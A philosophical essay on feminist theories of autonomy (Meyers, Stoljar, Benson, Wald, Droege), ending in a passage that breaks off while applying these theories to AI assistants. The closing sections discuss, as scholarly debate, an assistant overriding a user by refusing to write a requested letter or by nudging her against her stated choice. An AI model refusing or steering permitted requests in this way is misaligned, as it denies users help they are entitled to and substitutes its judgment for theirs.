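Meyers avoids the feminists' dilemma by treating autonomy as a matter of degree, with three grades. A minimally autonomous person has at least some disposition to consult herself and to act on her own beliefs. A fully autonomous person has "a complete repertory of well developed and well coordinated autonomy skills", along with many other abilities and a good deal of factual knowledge. Medial autonomy covers everything in between, and Meyers doesn't think anyone can draw sharp lines between the grades.

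Full autonomy takes factual knowledge and ordinary abilities as well as autonomy skills. A woman who has decided to leave her village needs to know what a room in the city costs, and it would help if she could drive. A society can hold women back by keeping them from learning such things, even if it doesn't impair their ability to reflect.

Minimally autonomous people use their skills awkwardly. They examine themselves only crudely, their commitment to their own desires is shaky, and they tend to back away from any priority that seems abnormal. They may plan particular matters, but Charles takes medial and full autonomy to also require control over the basic direction of one's life. Meyers concludes from the psychological research that women are most likely to be at the lower end of the medial range, and men well inside it. She adds that men and women also use their skills in different areas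 of life.

A person can be autonomous in one area and not in another. Meyers describes "pockets" of autonomy, which are particular actions, and "threads", which are a person's policies on particular matters. A woman who had no choice about having a child may still raise the child in a way that reflects her authentic self.

A farmer's wife who never asked herself whether she wanted to marry or have children might still use introspection, imagination, reasoning and volition well in raising her son. When he is slow to read, she notices that the schoolmaster's drills upset her as well as the boy, thinks of other things he might enjoy reading, and finds that he does better with seed catalogues. When her mother-in-law says that he needs a beating, she refuses. Yet she asks her husband how to vote. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are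 autonomous in general but, on some views, have no control over their smoking.

### Three clerks who don't apply

The farmer's wife plainly has the skills, so a failure to learn them does not explain her deference over the election. People who fail to act for themselves may be suffering from different harms, which are easy to confuse because they lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose three women work as clerks in a post office, and none applies when the manager's job falls vacant. Irene reads the notice but doesn't ask herself whether she would like the job. Nobody has ever encouraged her to think about what she wants from work, so she hasn't developed the skill, and she assumes such notices are meant for other people.

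Ruth has thought about the job for weeks and wants it. But the last woman who applied was put on the early shift for a year, and Ruth's husband stops speaking to her whenever she mentions working longer hours. She decides to keep quiet. Ruth has the skills, but the people around her discourage her from using them.

Dora would apply tomorrow if the post office promoted women, but it doesn't. She lacks an option on which to use her skills.

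An assertiveness course might help Irene. Offering it to Ruth would treat her sensible estimate of the penalties as a personal failing, when she needs protection from those penalties. Dora needs the post office to change its rule. The harms can also cause one another. If Ruth keeps quiet for twenty years, she may lose the habit of asking herself what she wants, and a girl who has never seen a woman manager may grow up like Irene.

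Meyers doesn't separate these harms when she explains why she thinks girls' upbringing is worse for autonomy. One of her reasons is that women have fewer life plans to choose from. Charles takes this to mean that women "are offered, or can recognize," fewer options, which covers both Dora and Irene. Another is that women have less independence of mind, so they don't always act on what they know about themselves. This could describe either Ruth or a woman who never developed much resolve. If a study finds that women give way more often than men, we can't tell from that alone how many of them are in Ruth's position.

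### Power over one's circumstances

Philosophers disagree about whether Dora lacks autonomy or only lacks opportunity. Marina Oshana holds that a person with no power over her circumstances lacks autonomy, however skilled she is. Khader calls theories "socially constitutive" if they hold that oppressive conditions themselves limit self-direction. Khader also mentions that when a victim of racism joins an anti-racist movement, Meyers sees a model of autonomy, while Oshana sees a central example of its loss.

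Oshana's side of the argument is appealing because self-government ought to make some difference to what happens. In *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Killmister compares a person who can't put her values into practice to a captain who plots a course and issues orders while the ship stays tied to the dock. It would be odd to say he was commanding a voyage.

But the activist has thought about what racism has done to her life, decided what to do about it and made sacrifices to do it. Ranking her as less autonomous than a comfortable man who has never had to think about such things seems backwards. It also repeats the insult that worried Meyers at the start, because an observer who calls the activist non-autonomous may then discount her opinion.

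The two views are closer than this case suggests. Meyers counts a narrow range of life plans among the threats to women's autonomy, so skills aren't all that matters to her. She also says that fully autonomous people can lack control over their lives only for special reasons, such as the inevitable limits on what people can do. Racism isn't one of those limits, so on Meyers's scale the activist can use her skills superbly and still fall short of full autonomy. Meyers and Oshana disagree about whether powerlessness removes autonomy or reduces it. The answer matters little in Dora's case, as long as nobody concludes that the fault lies in her.

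### Practising with a friend

Irene's case is different because she does need to develop her skills. When Meyers discusses how people acquire them, she concentrates on child-rearing and education, and it is too late for those to help a woman of forty. Keller asks how someone who grew up without much autonomy can still acquire it.

Keller defends care ethics, which treats maintaining relationships and responding to other people's needs as central to morality. Critics complain that this encourages women to sacrifice themselves. Keller replies that relationships are also where people learn to be autonomous, since somebody has to care enough about a person to teach her. Keller discusses only moral autonomy, but the process she describes would work as well for a decision about a job.

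People who face a hard decision often turn to a friend, who can suggest solutions they hadn't thought of and help them imagine how each would turn out. Suppose a friend asks Irene what she would change first if she ran the post office. Irene is surprised to find that she has an answer, and then several. She is using her imagination and judgment, though she might never have started on her own. In Keller's dialogical model, people can exercise many of the skills of autonomy in conversations like this.

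Keller also limits the friend's role, because only Irene can notice her own pride or shame, examine those feelings, and decide whether a course of action is compatible with her self-respect. A friend who makes these judgments for her "has overstepped her bounds" and takes away the autonomy she was trying to encourage.

The friend can still comment on Irene's feelings, as long as she doesn't decide for Irene what they mean or what to do about them. Irene may learn something if the friend says, "You sat up straight when you talked about the opening hours."

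Keller's model also depends on having the right friend. If everyone Irene knows believes that managers should be men, talking to them will strengthen the assumption that kept her from applying. Her upbringing may also have influenced her choice of friends. Conversation can repair some of the damage oppression does, but the people most thoroughly trained to defer may have the fewest people to talk to about it.

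### Harmful upbringing and ordinary upbringing

Ordinary upbringing also shapes a child before she can consent to it. Killmister therefore asks whether theories of autonomy can draw a principled distinction between harmful and harmless socialization, and explain how the harmful kind does damage.

Killmister describes two invented cases. Julie and Meredith are young women who have each recently begun a relationship with a much older man. One morning, each woman's partner remarks that he would find her more attractive if she had larger breasts. Both women think it over, and Julie leaves her partner while Meredith decides to have surgery. Killmister expects most readers to have doubts only about Meredith, and she asks what further information a theory would need before it could support or remove those doubts.

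Roughly, on Alfred Mele's theory, a value isn't a person's own if other people instilled it in a way that bypassed her capacity for self-control and she can't now get rid of it, unless other values of her own support it. Killmister objects that parents have to teach children to respect reasons and evidence before the children can reason. If Julie's parents did this well, her critical thinking would count against her autonomy under Mele's condition.

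Natalie Stoljar looks instead at the content of the norms a person acts on, and argues that a woman isn't autonomous if those norms are false and oppressive. This matches most people's reactions to Julie and Meredith, but Killmister objects that the theory doesn't explain those reactions. If being autonomous simply means being free of oppressive norms, it can't explain how such norms damage autonomy.

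Killmister doesn't apply this test to Meyers's theory, which she notes shares features with her own, but the theory would do fairly well. It holds that an upbringing is harmful to the extent that it leaves autonomy skills undeveloped or teaches a child not to use them. This explains how the damage happens, and it doesn't count against Julie that her parents taught her to think before she could agree to it. The theory also suggests sensible questions about Meredith, such as whether she noticed how the remark made her feel, whether she pictured herself refusing, and whether she could have kept refusing if he had sulked.

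Meyers can say that one childhood did more damage than another, but she can't name the point at which ordinary neglect becomes harmful socialization. Every upbringing neglects something, and it is fairly ordinary for a boy never to learn to talk about his feelings. Killmister could hardly object to the lack of a sharp boundary, since autonomy comes in degrees on her theory too.

False beliefs cause more difficulty. Killmister imagines a cult that teaches members their leader is a god. A member might be observant, imaginative and strong-willed, and use these abilities to work out how best to obey. Killmister can say directly that the cult has reduced his autonomy, because she counts knowledge of the world as a dimension of autonomy. Meyers can say only that he is not fully autonomous, since full autonomy requires factual knowledge as well as skill. This seems too mild, because the cult has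 misled him about the main thing in his life.

Meyers's test also doesn't reliably identify oppression. Martin's upbringing fails it although nobody oppressed him, and the upbringing of a girl in a harshly patriarchal village might pass because an aunt taught her to think for herself. Killmister accepts a similar result for her own theory. This is reasonable, because oppression is also wrong for other reasons. The post office, for example, treats Dora unjustly even though her skills are unimpaired.

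### What institutions owe

If home, school and work together left Irene without the skills, telling her to work on herself puts the whole burden on her for something that others did. In *Life as an Adjunct*, Droege argues that governments owe people a remedy, starting from her own career. She teaches philosophy on temporary contracts, without the benefits that permanent staff receive, because she gave priority to her family. She reflected on that choice, endorsed it, and as far as she can tell nobody coerced her. By the standards of a theory close to Meyers's, she acted autonomously. Yet she often feels powerless, and she describes herself as highly autonomous in her family life and less autonomous every day in her professional life.

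Droege blames this conflict on the way societies organize paid work, not on any weakness in the woman's skills. That organization makes the role of an ideal employee incompatible with the role of a mother. A government that treats the conflict as the woman's private problem can point to her consent and avoid the question of why her options were so poor.

Droege argues that liberal governments base their authority on the free choices of their citizens, and that those choices can support a government only if citizens are able to reflect on them. She concludes that governments must provide what reflection requires, including education, varied media, and freedom of speech and association. Droege could understand her own situation because she had a long education and a feminist mother. She calls this luck, and thinks that nobody's capacity for autonomy should depend on it.

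She argues that governments must also change the structures that limit what people can do with their skills. In her view, a government becomes more legitimate as its citizens become more autonomous. She wants governments to address the gender pay gap and inflexible careers. Rules that open jobs to women aren't enough if a woman who takes one still does a second day's work at home and can't find affordable childcare.

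The argument for education is the stronger of the two. A government that relies on people's consent has a clear reason to make sure they can think about what they are consenting to. Whether the government must keep increasing their autonomy is less clear, because one might hold that beyond some point it is legitimate enough. Droege may not need the claim about legitimacy anyway. If women do most of the unpaid work and lose income and standing as a result, fairness is already a reason to change the arrangement.

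Public remedies are harder to apply within families. Meyers traces much of the damage to the home, and while a school can teach children to consider alternatives, no law could easily have stopped Martin's parents from making him feel guilty. Droege quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's proposal that liberal societies should tolerate a minority's practices even when they violate women's rights, provided that the women choose to take part. Friedman adds that the women must have real alternatives, be free from coercion and manipulation, and have had an upbringing capable of giving them autonomy competency. A community that raises its daughters to obey would probably fail the last condition, even if every daughter said she was content. To enforce that condition, the state would have to intervene in how parents raise their children. Otherwise, it would be relying on consent that it had good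 reason to doubt.

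## Can a skilled person endorse her own subordination?

Imagine a woman whose upbringing in a strict religious community gave her autonomy competency. She reads her own moods well, has pictured life in the city in some detail, argues better than her brothers and doesn't give in to pressure. After a year of thought, she decides that a wife ought to obey her husband, and she marries on those terms. Meyers's theory appears to count her as autonomous. Several philosophers think a theory with this result must be wrong.

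### Stoljar's feminist intuition

Natalie Stoljar, whose view Killmister criticized for leaving the damage to autonomy unexplained, made the best-known case against procedural accounts in a 2000 essay. She begins from what she calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". Wald (2010), in *Barriers to Self-Rule*, points out that Stoljar doesn't argue for the intuition. Stoljar instead asks which theories can explain it.

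Stoljar's example comes from *Taking Chances* (1975), in which Kristin Luker reported interviews with women who were having sex, did not want to become pregnant and used no contraception. The women explained this in various ways, but many seemed to be following norms about how a woman should behave with men. A woman might feel, for instance, that carrying contraceptives would make it look as if she had planned to have sex. Stoljar also discusses the norm that pregnancy and motherhood make a woman worthier, which she says is false.

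Applied to Meyers, the objection has three premises:

1. A preference is not autonomous if norms that oppress the person have influenced it.
2. A person can use well-developed autonomy skills and still have such a preference.
3. On Meyers's theory, a preference that a person reaches by using well-developed autonomy skills is autonomous.

It follows that Meyers's theory counts some preferences as autonomous when they aren't. The third premise roughly restates the theory, so the argument depends on the other two. To support the second, Stoljar argues that a woman can hold an oppressive norm as consistently and wholeheartedly as any other, and that it can survive her scrutiny just as well. It differs from other norms only in its content, which a procedural account ignores.

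The first premise already includes a correction by Wald. In Stoljar's wording, a husband who orders his wife about because he believes in feminine obedience would also lack autonomy, which seems to excuse him. Wald therefore limits the intuition to norms that oppress the person who acts on them.

The word "influenced" causes more trouble. Hardly anyone's preferences are free of such influence, and Stoljar elsewhere speaks of women whom these norms "overly" influence. In a 2014 chapter, Meyers considers what "overly" might mean. Perhaps a woman loses autonomy if she conforms too often, or if she conforms to the most harmful norms. Or perhaps she loses it if she conforms mainly to fit a feminine mould, but not if she has reasons of her own. On this last reading, two women could make the same choice and only one of them lack autonomy. Telling them apart would require asking how each came to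 choose as she did, which is the kind of question Meyers's theory already addressed.

### Benson's student

Paul Benson's work supports the second premise. In a 1991 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body shape. She appears to have absorbed the idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance.

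Benson is arguing against John Christman, who holds that a desire is a person's own if she paid attention to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted it if she had paid attention. Benson replies that the student probably wouldn't have resisted, because if she had watched herself learning to care about her looks, she would have thought she was learning something true.

The same problem arises for autonomy skills. The student may notice through introspection that she feels low after parties, but blame her skin. She can vividly imagine how she would look after a course of treatment. She uses reasoning to work out which treatments are worth the money. When her friends say that she looks fine and should come out for pizza, she has the resolve to refuse. All four skills are working, but she uses them to serve the norm, and reflection won't expose a standard if she judges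 everything else by it.

Benson's early explanation was that people like the student lack normative competence, the ability to recognize the standards that apply to their conduct, appreciate them and use them in judging what to do. But the student is very good at applying the standards of the people around her, so the Encyclopedia asks what other standard Benson can use to call her incompetent.

Susan Wolf answers that there are objective moral reasons. Her example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and wholeheartedly adopts his values. Wolf argues that JoJo isn't responsible for his cruelty, because his childhood left him unable to tell right from wrong. Similarly, one could say that the student isn't autonomous, because her upbringing left her unable to see what makes a person valuable.

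Wald objects that this confuses governing oneself with getting things right, which Benson later called "orthonomy". He imagines people exactly like us whom a demon deceives about everything, including what is valuable, and sees no reason to think they would govern themselves any less than we do. The example is not as clear as he suggests, since a demon who decides what everyone believes looks a lot like a ruler. His argument from history is better. Wolf's condition would imply that most people in ancient times lacked autonomy, unless they could discover the correct moral values. It seems more natural to say that they ran their own lives and were mistaken about some important things.

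### Why Meyers rejects the first premise

Meyers calls a theory "value-saturated" if it requires autonomous people to reject particular bad values or live by particular good ones. Stoljar's intuition, in its strongest form, leads to such a theory. Susan Babbitt, who denied that the concept of autonomy applies to the Deferential Wife, goes further. According to Meyers, Babbitt's view implies that a member of a marginalized group with the talent for medical research can't autonomously decide to be a pharmacist instead.

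Meyers thinks that value-saturated theories of autonomy settle too much in advance. Feminists have long complained that other people silence women, and using a theory to dismiss some women's ideas of how to live before hearing their reasons risks doing the same. Feminist values have also changed a good deal, and feminists still argue about them. A theory that builds in today's values may wrongly classify a woman as lacking autonomy when she has thought carefully and chosen something feminists now dislike. It may also classify a woman as autonomous when she has merely picked up approved opinions from her friends.

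Meyers adds that such theories make individual women responsible for too much. If a woman in a harshly patriarchal town can be autonomous only by defying its norms, she has to find a way around them alone or accept that she doesn't govern herself. Meyers would rather give that responsibility to social movements and people with power.

Stoljar has a reply to the argument from changing values. A theory can define autonomy without implying that we can always tell who has it. On her view, a norm that oppresses women undermines their autonomy even if feminists have not yet recognized it as oppressive. But Meyers also claims that value-saturated theories leave out choices that women make for themselves, and she uses an extreme case to argue this.

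In a 2000 article on female genital cutting, Meyers writes that some women who go along with the practice have concluded that tradition, the unity of their community, or marriage and children matter more than bodily integrity. She argues that people would have to agree about values far more than they do now before anyone could say that such women never choose autonomously.

Her claim is about women who decide for themselves, so it does not defend cutting a young girl, who decides nothing. It also does not show that the practice is good, because a person can autonomously choose something harmful. The claim is more plausible than it first sounds, because a woman's reasons may be realistic. If no man in her district will marry a woman who hasn't been cut, and an unmarried woman there has no income, she may hate the practice and still judge that refusing would leave her worse off. She would then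 resemble Ruth, the clerk who kept quiet about the manager's job because of the penalties.

The woman who believes that an uncut woman is unclean is a harder case for Meyers, because she doesn't see herself as making the best of a bad situation. Meyers answers that such beliefs are less likely to last in someone with well-developed skills.

### What imagination can expose

Meyers supports this answer with education programmes about genital cutting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, one programme invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and take them seriously. Another asked women to empathize with those who had developed infections, and with the families of women and girls who had died. In a third, participants imagined the lives of women from other cultures who shared their religion.

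The third exercise shows why Meyers relies so heavily on imagination. Suppose a woman has always assumed that her faith requires cutting. Once she pictures a devout woman in another country who prays as she does, raises children and has never been cut, she has to ask whether the requirement comes from her religion or from her village. A norm that had seemed fixed now looks like a local custom, and nobody in the programme has had to tell her that she was wrong.

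Meyers thinks programmes like these increase women's autonomy, but the exercises aren't entirely neutral. Whoever designed them had the women imagine grieving families, and could instead have chosen a contented grandmother who is proud of having kept up the custom. A woman who refuses cutting afterwards may also have changed her mind because she learned about infection, and her imagination may be no better than before. Learning this is still a gain on Meyers's theory, but it isn't evidence that better skills help women notice norms they have absorbed.

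In the 2014 chapter, she says that women are less likely to submit to oppressive practices, and more likely to join others in resisting them, if they have a full set of well-developed skills, exercise them often, and use them for important decisions or when they sense trouble in their lives. She expects this to hold generally and in the long run, but says that no capacity for autonomy guarantees it.

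Benson's student can sense that something is wrong, because she regularly feels bad about herself. If a friend asked which people she most admires, she might realize that she has no idea what half of them weigh. But if the obedient daughter is content, and her faith, friendships and marriage all support one another, she feels no conflict that might prompt her to reconsider her values. Meyers seems to see this danger. In her 2000 article, she warns proponents of value-neutral theories like her own not to forget that a well-integrated, smoothly functioning self might need "rigorous scrutiny and drastic overhaul". This concession is awkward because she had treated an integrated personality as the aim of autonomy competency.

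### Neutral about choices, but not free of values

Benson later argued that Meyers's theory isn't neutral. Meyers holds that a person who lacks self-respect may fail to develop autonomy competency, and self-respect is a moral attitude. He therefore classified her account as weakly substantive, between the neutral theories and Stoljar's.

Meyers answered in 2014 that this treats two questions as one. The first is whether a theory restricts what autonomous people can choose. She arranges theories on a scale, from value-neutral ones that leave every choice open, through "value-laden" ones that limit how far a person can go along with oppression, to value-saturated ones. The second is which values a theory uses to describe the process of choosing, and nearly every theory uses some. Even rational choice theory, which economists regard as a model of neutrality, assumes that it is good to be consistent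 and to know the relevant facts.

On the first question, Meyers places her view at the neutral end. On the second, she agrees that her view draws on many values, including creativity, self-esteem, resilience and readiness to correct oneself. She compares it to the experimental method, which depends on valuing accurate data and repeatable results but doesn't determine what scientists will study or find.

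She adds that a person can have all these qualities without governing herself. A woman might be perceptive, inventive and tenacious in raising children who are perfect by other people's standards, and never ask whether this life suits her. Benson's student may likewise be using her abilities on her appearance without ever having asked what she wants to care about. But this point doesn't help with her case if she does ask, and sincerely answers that she wants to be beautiful because beauty is what makes a woman matter.

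Self-esteem may matter more to Meyers's position here than her comparison with science suggests. If a skilled person has a secure sense of her own worth, then a woman who obeys her husband because she thinks she is worth less than him is not fully autonomous. But a woman who obeys out of religious devotion, and believes she is her husband's equal before God, may still be fully autonomous. So Meyers can accept that an autonomous woman could choose a life of obedience, while doubting one common reason for choosing it. This brings her closer to Stoljar than their disagreement about neutrality suggests, because many of the cases that prompt the feminist intuition involve women who undervalue themselves.

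### Losing trust in one's own judgment

Wald tries to keep both Stoljar's intuition and a procedural account. He accepts Meyers's view that autonomy is an activity that takes skill, and argues that oppression interferes with the activity by destroying people's trust in themselves.

He starts from the film *Gaslight* (1944), in which a man marries a young woman so that he can steal her aunt's jewels. To hide what he is doing, he cuts her off from her friends and convinces her that she is losing her memory and seeing things. By the end she hardly knows what to believe. Benson had described a version without a villain, set in the nineteenth century. A passionate, excitable woman trusts her husband, a doctor who sincerely diagnoses her as hysterical. She accepts the diagnosis because the medical science of her day supports it, and she becomes helpless and disoriented.

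Benson thought the wife in the film had lost her sense of being worthy to answer for what she does. Wald thinks she has lost self-trust instead. Her husband attacks her memory and perception, and keeps her from people who could tell her the truth. People use all of these to find things out, and none of them has much to do with moral worth.

Wald uses "self-trust" to mean a belief that one is competent in what one is doing and has the right motives for it. Everyone lacks it sometimes, and some doubt is healthy. A teenager who has just left home may distrust most of her decisions for a while. Wald thinks a lack of self-trust threatens autonomy only when it affects many of a person's important everyday decisions and she can't see how to overcome it.

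A lack of self-trust can block a woman's skills in several ways. Suppose she works out that she would like to run the post office. If she doesn't trust that conclusion, she may drop it as soon as her mother says the job would make her miserable, and adopt her mother's view of what she wants. Or she may keep the conclusion but get no confidence from it. Remembering that they really want the job would steady most people before an interview, but it does little for someone who suspects she is wrong about what she wants. Most often, Wald thinks, she won't ask what she wants at all, because she expects any answer to be no better than a guess, and so her skills never develop.

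Wald insists that this is still a procedural account. He can conceive of a being that uses autonomy skills perfectly without any self-trust, but he thinks such a human is extremely unlikely. Self-trust is therefore a practical requirement for using the skills, not a further rule about what people may value.

Wald connects self-trust with oppression through Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrong of treating someone unfairly as a source of knowledge, for instance by doubting her word because she is a woman. Carolyn McLeod, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an ordinary example. Anna has a miscarriage at six weeks and is in turmoil. People tell women in her position that it was a blessing in disguise, or that at least they didn't lose a baby. Because nobody treats her grief as reasonable, Anna begins to doubt that she can understand her own feelings.

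Wald's account shows how a woman can reason well and still not govern herself, and it doesn't require a list of forbidden preferences. But it covers women whom oppression has made unsure of themselves, and Stoljar's intuition was also about women who are sure. People gain self-trust partly from having others agree with them. An obedient daughter who has always heard how sensible she is may trust her judgment completely, while her rebellious sister, whom everyone calls foolish, doubts herself. The Encyclopedia makes a similar point about theories that require autonomous people to answer for their choices, since women who have embraced oppressive norms often defend them with confidence.

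### Pursuing independence by the means at hand

All the women so far either accept subordination or put up with it. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* adds cases in which women pursue independence in ways that strengthen their subordination. One is a university student who performed in violent, degrading pornography. She told an interviewer that the work made her feel like a "strong, independent woman" and that she was in control.

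The other comes from Susan Bordo's study of anorexia. Bordo doesn't deny that anorexia is a serious illness, but she thinks it also has a meaning for the young women who suffer from it. They live in a culture that associates self-control and freedom with the mind and with men, and neediness with the female body. By mastering their bodies, they try to show that they have the qualities their culture denies to women. The attempt leaves them frail and takes time and energy they might have spent on their talents, and in the end they come close to the old ideal of a woman who wants nothing and takes up little room.

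Neither side of the debate describes these women well. Stoljar would say they have absorbed oppressive norms, but they are partly rebelling against those norms, and they are pursuing autonomy itself. Proceduralists mostly look for external obstacles to reflection, such as threats or a lack of schooling, and the university student apparently faced neither.

The expressivist view starts from Hegel's idea that people don't know what they want until they have tried to express it. Someone who cares vaguely about justice might begin by posting about it online, find this shallow, join a local group, and discover in the process what she had cared about. But people depend on their society for forms of expression that others will understand. If a society treats a woman's body as an obstacle to her freedom, or sexual display as the way for her to be powerful, she may express her wish for independence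 in those terms. Acting on that wish then changes what she wants and how she sees herself.

Meyers could accept much of this, since on her theory, too, people learn what they want partly by acting. But the expressivist view reveals a limit to autonomy skills. Imagination and conversation both depend on the ideas available to people. When psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder, a gay patient who listened to his analyst with an open mind might have concluded that he should try to change. Being more reflective and willing to consider criticism could have left him worse off, because neither he nor his analyst had a better way of understanding his desires.

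The view is a sketch, and it leaves open when a distorted attempt at independence stops being autonomous. But it suggests a different remedy. If the problem is what a society takes femininity or freedom to mean, women will have to change those meanings together, and practicing reflection individually won't be enough.

### What training would leave in place

If Stoljar and Benson are right about the second premise, teaching people autonomy skills will leave some oppressive preferences untouched. It should help most when a woman has learned to ignore some discontent or doubts a sound judgment, and least when she is content and confident and everyone she knows shares her standards. Oppression may well produce both kinds of women, and a teacher can't assume either that none of the confident ones need help or that all of them do.

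Andrea Westlund imagines two religious women who both accept a subordinate place. One is willing to consider and respond to other people's criticisms, even if they never persuade her, while the other isn't. Westlund counts only the first as self-governing. Meyers doubts that autonomy always requires this willingness, because a person can question herself in private, but she agrees that it is a good enough sign of autonomy for a doctor or social worker deciding whether to interfere with someone's choice. The obedient daughter is probably autonomous by this test, though Stoljar would still say that she isn't.

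Meyers and Stoljar would judge training in reflection differently. Suppose Benson's student takes a good course in it, gives up the diets and keeps the expensive haircuts, which she says she enjoys. Meyers could consider the course a complete success, while Stoljar would consider it a failure to the extent that the old norm still influences what the student enjoys. But a teacher who kept asking questions until the student gave up the haircuts too would have decided on the answer beforehand, and the student would have good reason to stop trusting the questions.

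## Deferring, overriding or cultivating

A college has offered Clare a place on a dental nursing course, and she asks an AI assistant to write a letter turning it down. She says that her husband prefers her at home and that she is content with that. A teacher has a whole term to find out which students welcome her questions, but the assistant has to respond to Clare within seconds, with no other information about her.

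An AI assistant could defer to a user by treating what she says she wants as settled and helping her get it. It could override her by acting against her stated wish, based on its own or its developer's view of what would be good for her. Or it could cultivate her autonomy skills by helping her exercise and develop them while leaving the choice to her.

Clare might get the same letter from all three kinds of assistant. A deferring assistant would just give it to her. A cultivating assistant might give it to her and offer to talk through the decision before she posts it. An overriding assistant would more likely refuse to write it, but it might write it and add remarks designed to change her mind.

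### The case for deferring

Clare knows far more about her life than she put in her message. Perhaps her husband works nights, or she started a similar course at twenty and hated it. People rarely give all their reasons when they ask for a letter, so a short message doesn't show that she decided without thinking.

The reason she does give may also be better than it sounds. Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that when oppressed people seem to be mistaken about what would improve their lives, they are often judging correctly what they would lose from a change. She imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and promotes her own interests only indirectly, because her colleagues might otherwise think her hostile. Lydia may be helping to keep these expectations in place, but she also gets better cases and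 a better chance of promotion, which she, and not her adviser, could lose if she were persuaded to stop.

Fairness is another reason to defer. If a man asks an assistant for a letter turning down a post abroad because his wife wants to stay near her mother, the assistant will write it, and most people will think he is being considerate. Clare can reasonably expect the same service.

Deferring fits a common idea of what assistants are for. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as a system that plans and carries out actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Clare expects a letter, so an assistant that defers to her writes one. But Gabriel and his co-authors, most of them at Google, also argue that relationships with assistants should preserve autonomy and shouldn't rest on unwarranted emotional or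 material dependence. They think people will consult assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals, and that the technology will influence who people want to become.

An assistant can defer to Clare's preference without praising it. If it tells her that putting family first is a wonderful decision, it goes beyond deferring and gives her a reason to hold that preference more firmly. The praise would be as intrusive as a lecture on women's careers, though she would be less likely to object to it.

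Even without praise, writing the letter for Clare may have an effect. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, worry that assistants increasingly anticipate people's initiatives and so "intercept" them. They point out that generative tools remove many of the choices a writer used to make, and ask whether people can feel the results are theirs. If Clare wrote the letter herself, she would have to finish a sentence beginning "I am unable to take up the place because", and might pause over it. The assistant fills in "for family reasons" before she has had to think of a reason.

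Deferring may have this drawback, but nobody knows how large it is. Schiller and colleagues offer a framework for asking such questions but don't measure how often people reconsider a decision while writing about it. They also retell Plato's story of King Thamus, who feared that writing would make people dependent on written reminders, and remark that hardly anyone now regards writing as a danger to humanity. Also, Clare could have copied a polite refusal from a book of model letters, and few people would have blamed the book for cutting her reflection short.

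### The case for overriding

Suppose Clare had added that her husband reads her messages and has taken away her bank card. Her statement that she is content would then be poor evidence, because she might be writing what he wants to see. Turning down the course would also have worse consequences, since a wage of her own might let her leave him.

Overriding is most likely to be justified in cases like this, where the stakes are high and the user may not be speaking freely. Yet it is unclear what the assistant should do. Refusing to write the letter might expose Clare to her husband's anger, and she can write one herself in five minutes. The assistant could tell her about a confidential helpline, if it can do so safely, but that wouldn't be overriding, because it would give her information and leave the decision with her.

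The general argument for overriding a person's choice is that doing so can protect her autonomy. Marina Oshana, who thinks people without power over their circumstances lack autonomy, accepts that strong paternalistic interference is sometimes needed to protect a competent person's autonomy from her own conduct. If Clare gives up the course, she will depend on her husband's income. Some interference now might leave her with far more control over her life at forty-five, and someone could interfere for that reason without having any opinion about whether wives should work.

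Khader gives several reasons for feminists to resist this kind of argument. Overriding women's decisions supports the old belief that they are poor judges of their own interests. It can also make them worse off if they depend on the arrangements others want to end. And it hides information, because women who object to a reform may have noticed a fault that its supporters can't see. An assistant has less excuse than a government for ignoring these reasons. It knows almost nothing about Clare's circumstances, and if her marriage breaks down because of the course, it will not be there to help her find somewhere to live.

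Overriding can also be much gentler than refusing to help. The assistant might write two letters, put the acceptance first, and begin with "Before you give up this opportunity". Clare could still send the refusal letter, so she has lost no options. Economists and lawyers call this kind of influence a nudge. In the standard example, an employer enrols all its staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out. More of them end up with pensions than if they had to opt in, although they have the same choices.

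Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that nudging becomes dangerous when AI systems do it. A pension form influences one decision, whereas an assistant may frame hundreds of decisions a week for each user. He borrows the phrase "autocomplete for life" for a future in which people keep accepting the next suggestion and their priorities no longer originate with them. He thinks mild paternalism on this scale could turn into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". His argument applies to nudges in any direction, so it counts equally against an assistant that repeatedly praises wives for the wisdom of staying at home.

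### The argument for cultivating

Koralus describes a dilemma. People who face more and more complicated choices without help may become ineffective, which he calls a loss of agency. But if they let technology frame their choices, they may stop governing themselves, which he calls a loss of autonomy. To avoid both, he proposes building assistants that ask good questions and support open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did in conversation, so that users still form their own judgments.

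He reaches this proposal through Socrates and the faults of nudging, without relying on Meyers's theory of skills. Schiller and colleagues do cite Meyers, but for the idea that selves develop through relationships. It takes a further step to connect her theory of skills with assistants, and the connection yields a more specific argument:

1. How much a person's report tells us about what she really wants depends partly on her autonomy skills.
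2. People have these skills to different degrees, and training can improve them.
3. An assistant can help a person train them without choosing her ends.
4. Helping her in this way respects her more than deferring to her or overriding her.

If these premises are true, assistants should cultivate users' autonomy skills, at least when a decision matters and the user has time to think. Each premise is plausible but needs some correction.

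### What Clare's word is evidence of

Suppose two women say they are content at home. One helped out at a dental surgery last spring and noticed how she felt on those days and on the days she stayed in. The other has never thought about it. The first woman's statement is better evidence of what she really wants because she used introspection and some imagination to reach it.

Other skills affect a report less directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* separates the abilities a person needs to identify her authentic preferences from those she needs to live by them, such as resolve and self-control. It cites Meyers's 1989 book for the second group, although the skills Meyers describes cover both. Someone with little resolve may know that she wants to take the course and ask for the letter anyway. She would learn nothing new if an assistant asked her to explore her feelings.

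A report can also mislead for reasons unrelated to skill. Clare may be hiding her feelings from her husband, or she may think the course takes five days a week when it takes two. An assistant that attributed every doubtful report to weak introspection would miss both possibilities. It could resolve the second by checking the college's timetable.

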